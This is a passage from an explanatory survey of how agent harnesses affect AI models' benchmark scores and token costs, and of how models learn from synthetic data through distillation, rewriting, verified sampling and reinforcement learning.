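The harness determines what text the model receives. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). OpenCode, another programming harness, sends 7,000, and the minimal mini-SWE-agent sends 800. mini-SWE-agent offers one tool, a command line, while the other two add tools for searching and editing files.

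When the conversation outgrows the context window, the harness can stop, shorten old tool results, or replace earlier messages with a summary. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a harness that shortened old results and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the model fully solved 72 of 169 programming tasks, up from 43. That window is so small that Claude Code's instructions alone would fill about four fifths of it.

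A harness can also check the work and make the model try again. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the previous one. The models completed 51% of the chains on average. When they received a message after each failed request and had one chance to repair the work, they completed 59%. A harness can send such a message only if it has a reliable test to run. The model's own opinion is a poor substitute, since models asked whether finished code was correct were right 53% of the time.

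Finally, the harness limits the model's time, steps and text, and determines what happens when the model reaches a limit. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, stopped programming agents after 20 minutes and graded the code they had. Of the 81 attempts that ran out of time, 22 had already produced a correct solution.

### Studies that found large effects

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested five harnesses on 350 real problems from public software projects. With the model Qwen 3.6-flash, the best harness's solve rate was 27.4 percentage points higher than the worst's. With GLM 5.1, the gap was 12.5 points. These results came from single runs, but a later version of the paper averaged three runs for each of seven harnesses and still found a gap of 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash.

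The paper reports an even larger gap for the adapter, the software that connects a harness to the test. The OpenClaw harness, running GLM 5.1, solved 19.1% of the problems with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. With the minimal adapter, the model had to type out its changes in a strict format, and one wrong line number could make them unusable. With the full adapter, the model edited the files, and software worked out what had changed. Most of the 54-point difference therefore came from whether the agent could hand in its work, so it is a poor measure of programming ability.

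Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, studied tasks beyond programming. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered predictions before running five models in three harnesses. The first was a plain ReAct loop, the cycle of thoughts, actions and observations described earlier. In the second, the model took turns as planner, actor and rater. In the third, it wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, excluding attempts that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

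| Model | ReAct loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap in points | Gap between the two planning harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

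The study's headline result, the 28-point gap for Opus, doesn't isolate the effect of how each harness works, because the harnesses also had different tools. The ReAct loop had a web browser where the other two harnesses had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, and for three of the five models they scored within 5 points of each other. The crashes mostly affected the planning harnesses, and counting them as failures shrinks the gap for Opus to 14 points. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

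In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' accuracy and costs. In the strongest cases, a harness designed for a particular test reached the same accuracy as a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching harnesses in these cases would cut costs as much as roughly two years of progress. At a given cost, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when both moved to another harness, compared with 50% if the order were random.

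Most of these comparisons use the same baseline, a general-purpose harness in which the model does everything by writing Python. If that harness is unusually wasteful, the others will look better than they are. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a harness designed for one test may not do well on others.

### Studies that found small effects

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the agent completes half the time. Critics had suggested that METR's simple harnesses held the models back, so in February 2026 METR compared those harnesses with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, repeating the comparison on many random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically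 significant.

METR's tasks may not suit the commercial products, which people mostly use interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help to a user who didn't exist. A shortage of tokens probably wasn't the problem, since giving Claude Code four times as many barely changed its result.

Arjmandi compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses with deepagents, a harness that works with any developer's models, on 80 private programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in deepagents. With so few tasks, the margins of error are wide. For Opus, the true difference could range from 10 points in favour of deepagents to 7.5 points in favour of Anthropic's harness.

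Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real problems from Python projects. No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, each had the top score with at least two models. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model.

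### How much a score changes by itself

Liu and Han's main addition was to rerun the same model in the same harness with nothing changed. Models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed in a rerun. The median was also 13% when they swapped only the harness, but 26% when they swapped only the model.

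Thirteen percent of 45 tasks is about six tasks. If all six change between success and failure in the same direction, the score moves by 13 points, but if three change each way, it stays the same. A test with 45 tasks would therefore detect a real 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

A single run can be misleading even on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which would have counted as a statistically significant difference if Liu and Han had done only that run. No difference was significant when both runs were combined.

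Chance can therefore explain many published gains of a few points, but not the 24-point gap in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, which is the difference between averages over three runs of 350 tasks each.

### When the harness matters

One reason for that gap is the choice of harnesses. Liu and Han compared three harnesses built for programming, whereas most of those in *Claw-SWE-Bench* are general-purpose agents. The two studies have one model in common, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, its scores ranged from 71.5% to 81.7% across seven harnesses. On Liu and Han's larger set, its scores in the three harnesses, averaged over two runs, were less than 2 points apart. The tasks also differed, since most of those in *Claw-SWE-Bench* are in languages other than Python.

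Even among good harnesses, one missing feature can hurt a particular model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set. This model often wrote replies that exceeded the length limit. Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't, so 34 attempts ended there, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This supports the explanation, but the increase could still be chance.

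The same harness can help another model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, although the two scored almost the same on the larger set.

Missing features matter less when the model can work around them. mini-SWE-agent never trims the conversation, and with Qwen3.8-27B it overflowed the context window in 11 of 45 attempts, but the other harnesses also failed most of those tasks. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, the number of the hardest tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. Lewis's much larger gain from trimming came with a context window so small that almost any long task would overflow it.

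The type of task can also matter. Arjmandi's results for Claude Opus 4.8 were nearly tied because two large differences almost cancelled out. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on 61 tasks from companies' software and 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems, which gives an average difference of −1.25 points when weighted by the number of tasks. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 didn't show it, so it needs a new test. Still, a company that only maintains existing software would learn little from the average.

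Weaker models depended more on the harness in some tests, but not in all of them. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a small harness called nanobot scored 10.3 points below the best one with Qwen 3.6-flash, but only 2.1 points below it with the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Starace predicted the same pattern but found it only on GAIA's easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap. Its gap on the easier questions may have been small because it answered over 80% of them correctly in every harness, which left little room for improvement.

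### Costs vary more than scores

In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness sometimes cost less than 10% more than the cheapest and sometimes three to four times as much. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and there was no detectable difference in the number of tasks solved.

The harness with the shortest instructions doesn't always use the fewest tokens. Each step resends the earlier conversation to the model, so token use rises quickly with extra steps. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses despite having the shortest instructions.

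Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a far bigger difference. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose. Part of this gap probably comes from differences in how tokens were counted. With one model, Goose's figure works out to fewer than 800 tokens per turn, about as many as mini-SWE-agent needs for its instructions alone. Vats and Golev also list token accounting as a possible cause. The difference in price may also be smaller, because developers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed.

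Such counts are easy to get wrong, and Arjmandi had to correct some. An August version of the paper reported that a solved task cost 2.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's harness and 1.8 times as much as in OpenAI's. Arjmandi then found that the software had counted some of deepagents' tokens twice. The September version lowers the ratios to between 1.3 and 1.6 for Anthropic's harness and to 1.2 for OpenAI's. The ratio for Anthropic's harness is still uncertain because 58 runs left no record of their token use.

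### Is the advantage shrinking?

The UK AI Security Institute compared the best harnesses from outside developers with a simple ReAct loop on a programming benchmark. At first, even a new model in the simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent. The harnesses' advantage over the loop peaked in late 2024, at the increase of almost 40% mentioned earlier, and then began to shrink.

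The institute is unsure why the gap narrowed. Good harnesses may have become less important, scores may have come so close to the benchmark's ceiling that no harness can add much, or harness developers may have needed time to adapt to new models.

Results from 2026 fit the view that harnesses now add less to programming scores. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent usually kept up with two much larger products, and a year-old release of Claude Code did about as well as the current release when both used Claude Opus 5. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain in score but almost twice the token use. Harnesses may add less because developers now train models to plan, use tools and correct their mistakes, which harnesses once had to make them do. Gundlach and colleagues consider that future models may need simpler harnesses, but they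 expect harnesses to stay important or become more so.

### Models trained inside one harness

Training can also tie a model to a particular harness. Developers of open-weight programming models often fine-tune them on recorded attempts from one harness, usually OpenHands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested what happens when such a model moves to another. These are the results for Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B and the model its developers started from, as percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

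| Harness | Before training | After training in OpenHands | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2 | 49.7 | +24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8 | 46.0 | +19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6 | 35.8 | +8.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0 | 20.4 | +6.4 |

The trained model scored 29 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenHands. Most of the gain from training carried over to Claude Code, but only about a quarter carried over to mini-SWE-agent.

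Thangarajah and colleagues blame the training, because the original models' scores varied by fewer points. But training is only part of the explanation, since the original models also did badly in mini-SWE-agent. Another original model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a larger proportional drop than the trained model's.

SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B solved 52.6% of the tasks in OpenHands but only 8.4% in OpenCode, because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read. The model it was trained from solved more than twice as many there. Training on a wider mix of examples didn't solve the problem. A model trained that way solved about 50% of the tasks in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

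Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the models mainly learn a harness's planning habits, such as how to divide the work and when to stop exploring and start editing. Requiring two of the trained models to write a plan before starting raised their scores by about 2 points in Claude Code and OpenCode, far less than most of the losses. Plans from stronger models helped more, but those plans can also contain part of the solution.

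The largest developers can adapt the model and the harness to each other. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to Claude's strengths, which outside developers couldn't easily copy. They point to the pair's very high scores on one benchmark, but they can't show that joint training caused those scores.

Liu and Han found little sign that models do better in their own developer's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three runs with Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the others.

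## How can a model learn from text that a model wrote?

The recorded attempts that tied some programming models to one harness were synthetic data. Training on such data works, which may seem odd because text written by a model appears to contain nothing a model hadn't already learned.

The methods that work produce training text that is better than what the model would write on its own. A stronger model can write the text. A verifier, a check that accepts or rejects answers, can remove mistakes. The model can rewrite source text that contains facts it doesn't know. The developer can also use extra compute to search for better answers than the model gives on its first try. Many methods combine several of these.

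### What a closed loop cannot do

Suppose a model writes text, trains on it and repeats, with nothing else involved. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply a theorem called the data processing inequality to this loop. Let X be what the model should learn, such as which answers to a set of problems are correct, and let Zₜ be the model after t rounds. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much Z reveals about X. In the closed loop:

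I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

Each round can preserve what the model knows about X or lose some of it, but cannot add to it. If an outside signal S, such as a verifier's verdicts, also affects the training, the limit rises:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is the information about X that is in the signal but not already in the model. This is only an upper limit, so a model can still fail to learn from a good signal.

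Li, Sun and Deng saw a closed loop fail when they repeatedly trained a judge, a model that decides whether answers meet a user's requirements, on its own earlier verdicts. The judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation. It accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers stayed the same. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compared closed and open loops on the small artificial task of finding the hidden rule behind strings of bits. Accuracy reached 99% with an independent check and only about 54% without one.

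The theorem treats everything that follows from the weights as already known, however much computing it would take to work it out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the game-playing program AlphaZero to show why that computing matters. AlphaZero became superhuman without human data, using only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by the theorem's measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. But finding those moves takes computing. AlphaZero found good moves by searching ahead, then trained its network to predict what the search would choose. The paper proposes a measure of information that depends on how much computing the learner can do, and by that measure computing alone can create something new to learn.

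A language model can learn from its own answers by voting. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered over dozens of possibilities. If it answers 64 times, the most common answer will almost certainly be correct, and the developer can train the model to give that answer on the first try. But if the most common answer is wrong, this training reinforces the mistake.

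### Learning from a teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, the student trains on the teacher's answers, often with the reasoning written out, by next-token prediction. For a question x and a teacher's answer y, the loss is:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to each token the teacher wrote. The method needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher belongs to another company.

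An answer shows what the teacher chose, but its probabilities also show what it nearly chose. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, based distillation on this difference. A network that labels pictures might give a photo of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far tinier one of being a carrot, which tells a student that cars look more like trucks than like carrots. To make such small probabilities count, they divided the network's raw scores z by a "temperature" T:

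qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the raw scores for car, truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% at temperature T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 5.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large network gave for images of handwritten digits, after removing every 3 from the small network's training images. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once the researchers had adjusted its general tendency to answer "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

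Language models can learn from probabilities at every token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own probabilities at each position in the student's text. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give the loss for one answer as:

L = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log(pₜ(v) / qₜ(v))

Here pₜ(v) and qₜ(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token v at position t. The loss is zero where the two agree. Suppose only "add" and "multiply" are possible at some point in a maths solution. If the student gives "add" a probability of 70% and the teacher gives it 20%, the loss at that point is 0.58. If training lowers the student's probability to 30%, the loss drops to 0.03.

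Because the student writes the text, it gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. However, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, this loss doesn't account for good options that the student never produces. Training on the teacher's own answers does penalise the student for missing them.

The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation, but a teacher with higher scores doesn't always help. Li, Zuo and colleagues started with a student with 1.5 billion weights that reinforcement learning had already improved, and trained it with a teacher that had 7 billion weights and slightly higher scores. The student fell back to roughly its level before the reinforcement learning. Using a copy of the student from before the reinforcement learning as the teacher had almost the same effect. The larger model came from the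 same family as that copy, so the student apparently had nothing new to learn from it, despite its higher scores. In other tests, teachers that had gone through further reinforcement learning produced much larger gains.

### Rewriting text that people wrote

When a model rewrites a web page, most of the facts come from the page. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had models turn web pages into maths problems with worked solutions, lists of questions and answers, tables, or tutorials. For example, if a page says that a shop rents bicycles for £4 an hour and charges £10 for delivery, the rewritten version might ask what a three-hour rental with delivery costs and work out that 10 + 3 × 4 = 22. This gives practice in using prices that the original only mentions. The researchers then trained new models from scratch, usually on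 equal amounts of rewritten and original text.

A rewriter with 1 billion weights worked about as well as one with 27 billion, although one with 270 million did worse. If the new models had mainly been learning from the rewriter's knowledge, the largest rewriter should have helped most. The result suggests that rewriting takes some skill but that the knowledge comes mostly from the original pages.

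Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model rewrite each of 164,000 documents up to 32 times. They also split documents into pieces and had a model write, at each break, the reasoning that leads from the earlier text to what follows. Both methods made a new model better at predicting real web text it hadn't seen. Distillation may explain part of the gain, since the rewriter had 8 billion weights and the new model 300 million. Kim and colleagues doubt that it explains all of the gain, partly because more capable student models gained even more, but they worry about distillation more for the inserted reasoning than for the rewriting.

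### Instructions that a model writes for itself

After pretraining alone, a model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Self-Instruct, a method that Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in 2022, has such a model write its own training examples. People first write a small pool of tasks, 175 in the original work. In each round, the model reads a few tasks from the pool and writes new ones, each with an input and an answer. Software discards new tasks that are faulty or too similar to earlier ones and adds the rest to the pool. After the last round, the developer trains the model on the pool.

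Nothing in this process checks whether the answers are true, so it is unlikely to teach the model new facts. The human-written tasks and the filtering rules supply the outside information, which is what a useful request and reply look like. After training, the model replies in that way without examples in the prompt.

### Sampling solutions and keeping the correct ones

If software can check answers, a model can produce its own worked solutions for training. An early method for this is STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. It starts with questions that have known answers but no worked solutions. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The method keeps the reasoning that ends in the correct answer, trains the original model on it, and repeats the process with the improved model. When the model gets a question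 wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to that answer. The method then trains the model on this reasoning without the hint, so that the training also includes harder questions.

Later methods sample many solutions to each question and use other checks too, such as unit tests or proof checkers. Li, Sun and Deng call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on solutions that fail these checks.

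The results depend on how often the model succeeds and how reliable the check is. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one correct solution in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the check accepts every correct solution and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is p / (p + f(1 − p)). The table shows the results for 1,000 problems with 16 tries each, when the check wrongly accepts 5% of bad solutions:

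| | Model succeeds 20% of the time | Model succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct solution in 16 tries | 97% | 15% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 3,200 | 160 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 640 | 792 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 83% | 17% |

With a success rate of 1%, the model would need about 350 tries per problem for a 97% chance of a correct solution. More tries would not raise the share of accepted solutions that are correct, because the number of wrong ones would grow in proportion. For that share to reach 83%, the check could accept only about 0.2% of wrong solutions. Two independent checks that each accept 5% of wrong solutions would together accept 0.25%, but real checks often miss the same errors.

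Wrong solutions that pass the check contain the kinds of errors it misses, so training on them can teach the model to make those errors more often.

### Problems and environments that a model writes

The supply of questions with known answers is limited, so developers also have models write new problems. Much of this data is for training models to use tools, and tools can also check the data.

Suppose a developer wants practice tasks in repairing software. A model takes a working program that has tests, inserts a bug and writes a complaint a user might make. The harness runs the tests and keeps the task only if they passed before the change and at least one fails after it. An agent then tries to repair the program. If the tests pass again, the developer can train a model on the successful tool-use trajectory (the full record of the agent's reasoning, calls and results). The developer can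 also reuse the program and its tests as an environment for reinforcement learning.

Inserting a bug is usually easier than finding one, so a model can create tasks that it can't yet solve reliably. Mint-Agent's questions about company filings came from a similar process, which checked answers by recalculation instead of tests. If a model also writes the tests, they may be wrong or incomplete, which raises the share of bad solutions that pass.

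A developer can also assemble a trajectory from separate pieces instead of recording a real attempt. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a finding that complete real trajectories are much better starting data than assembled ones.

### Does this create ability or make it more reliable?

A model that trains on its own correct solutions could already write them, so researchers disagree about whether such training creates ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. Much of the argument is about pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is the ordinary score, and pass@256 comes closer to showing which problems the model can solve at all.

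Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The researchers compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with few tries, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more than the trained version in 128 tries. To check whether the originals were just guessing, the researchers read one model's reasoning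 on the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Distillation had a different effect. A model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner, beat the model it started from at every number of tries. This fits the information argument, since a teacher can supply solutions that the student would never have found.

However, pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise the figure but can still make the model's solutions less varied. After they trained a 7-billion-weight model, it could solve some problems that the original had failed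 in all 256 tries, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the original's on two difficult benchmarks.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses occur on problems that the original model rarely solved. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight tries have a 92% chance of all failing, and training may settle on a wrong approach before a correct solution appears.

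Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied the starting success rate directly. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Models that started at 0% stayed at 0% after reinforcement learning, and a small model that started at 0.3% reached only 0.7%. When they first raised the small model's rate to 8% with supervised fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5%.

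They also trained a model on a single competition maths problem that it had solved in 3.9% of tries. Rewarding only correct answers raised its success rate to 10%, while partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed enough reward can teach new behaviour. But the model could already solve the problem occasionally, and the partial credit guided it through the steps, as a teacher would. When the researchers first suppressed the correct answer until the model never gave it, neither reward led to any correct answers.

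Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes familiar steps more reliable, which lets a model complete long solutions. In a 50-step task like the one described earlier, increasing the success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 13. Every step was already familiar, but in practice the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

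The latest results suggest that wholly new solutions are rare, at least in maths and physics without tools. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the models they were based on. It divided each change in score into finishing within the token budget, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight tries. The last part, after subtracting problems lost in the same way, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, 3.5% held up under further checks.

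At tight token budgets, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit, and the original models closed most of that gap when they could write more. A test with a short limit can therefore overstate how much training taught the model.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that a few choices account for most of the gain. In the experiment, the original model wrote the text, but the trained model chose the token wherever their first choices differed, which was about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. The original model could evidently write most of a good solution but chose badly at a few points.

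Agents may gain more, because each search or test result gives them new information to build on. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight model on the same 200 questions. One copy imitated expert trajectories, and the other practised with a search tool under reinforcement learning. They then gave the original model and both copies 64 tries at each of 100 new questions in which the second search depends on the first. The original solved 77 at least once, the copy that practised solved 81, and the copy trained by imitation solved 73.

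The copy that had practised solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 22% of the time. The gap between the two trained copies is harder to attribute to chance, because the practised copy solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved. But the researchers had assembled the expert trajectories from notes on which passages held the answers, so imitating recordings of real attempts might have worked better.

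Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of tries grew, but that their individual actions were not generally better. In the same situation, the trained model chose the better next action in only 47% of cases in a programming task and 43% in a simple grid game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. The trained agents were better at recovering from mistakes, which takes extra turns. When the researchers allowed fewer turns, the agents' advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

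## How much does synthetic data help, and when does it do harm?

Synthetic data helps most when it adds to human-written text or when software can check it. In pretraining, a model can learn several times faster from a mix of rewritten and ordinary web pages than from ordinary pages alone. In post-training, a few thousand checked examples can raise an agent's score by 5 points or more. But models get worse when each generation trains only on text produced by the previous one.

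### Pretraining on rewritten web pages

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic text with ordinary web pages by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights on different mixes of the two. They had a 7-billion-weight model rewrite web pages in a polished style or as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. They then measured how well each trained model predicted human-written text from other sources.

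With plenty of training text, models trained on a mix of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web pages alone, and training on textbook chapters alone was notably worse. When textbook chapters made up a third of the mix, models did better than with web pages alone only after about 20 billion tokens.

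A factor of 10 can correspond to a modest drop in loss. Kang and colleagues fit their results with the formula:

L(D) = B / D^β + E

Here D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. If β were 0.3, halving the first term would take ten times as much text. If E were 2.5 and the first term 0.4, halving that term would lower the loss only from 2.9 to 2.7. A mix that achieves the same drop without extra text therefore counts as a tenfold speed-up.

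The web pages were also unfiltered. Developers normally remove low-quality pages first, so some of the speed-up may come from tidier text. The speed-up factor excludes the computing needed to rewrite the pages.

Using a larger model to rewrite text did not reliably give better results. In a separate test, text from a model with 8 billion weights worked better than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a model with 70 billion brought no further gain and did worse on the polished pages.

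Niklaus and colleagues used a harder comparison, because they started from web pages that had already passed a quality filter. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens each and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. The filtered pages alone scored 11.82, and the best existing collection of web text scored 13.77. These are the scores after a small model had rewritten the filtered pages in four formats:

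| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Repeated runs differed by less than half a point, so the original pages clearly helped in every format except maths problems. With a better rewriter, the table format reached 17.18. The researchers used that rewriter to produce FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours of chip time. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, written by a model with 70 billion weights, took about 352,000 hours.

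The gains were uneven. Compared with the best web collection, the table format raised the score on a reading comprehension test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of the improvement may come from training text that resembles the format of the tests. They found fewer passages matching the tests in the rewritten text than in the original pages, though such a search can miss reworded test questions.

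Kim and colleagues studied training when human-written text is scarce but computing power is not. They tuned the training of a model with 300 million weights to get as much as possible from only 200 million tokens of web text, including by repeating the text many times. Adding 32 rewrites of each document lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that the same improvement would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much web text.

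Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadoc" raised this factor to 1.64, and inserting written reasoning into the original document raised it to 1.80. At 1.80, the 200 million tokens were as useful as about 360 million. Megadocs let the researchers train for about five times as many steps before the model began to memorize the text, which explains why the advantage of megadocs grew with the number of rewrites. This factor is based only on human-written text, while Kang and colleagues' factor of 5 to 10 is based on all the training text, so the two are not comparable.

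Textbook chapters did poorly even though Microsoft's phi models had made such text popular. In 2023, Microsoft trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion weights, on about 7 billion tokens of filtered web code and textbook-style lessons and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved about half of a standard set of short Python problems, as many as some much larger models. But phi-1 had a narrow purpose and most of its training text came from the web, so its success doesn't show that textbook chapters can replace general web text. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of phi-4, a later model, acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

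### Post-training for reasoning and agents

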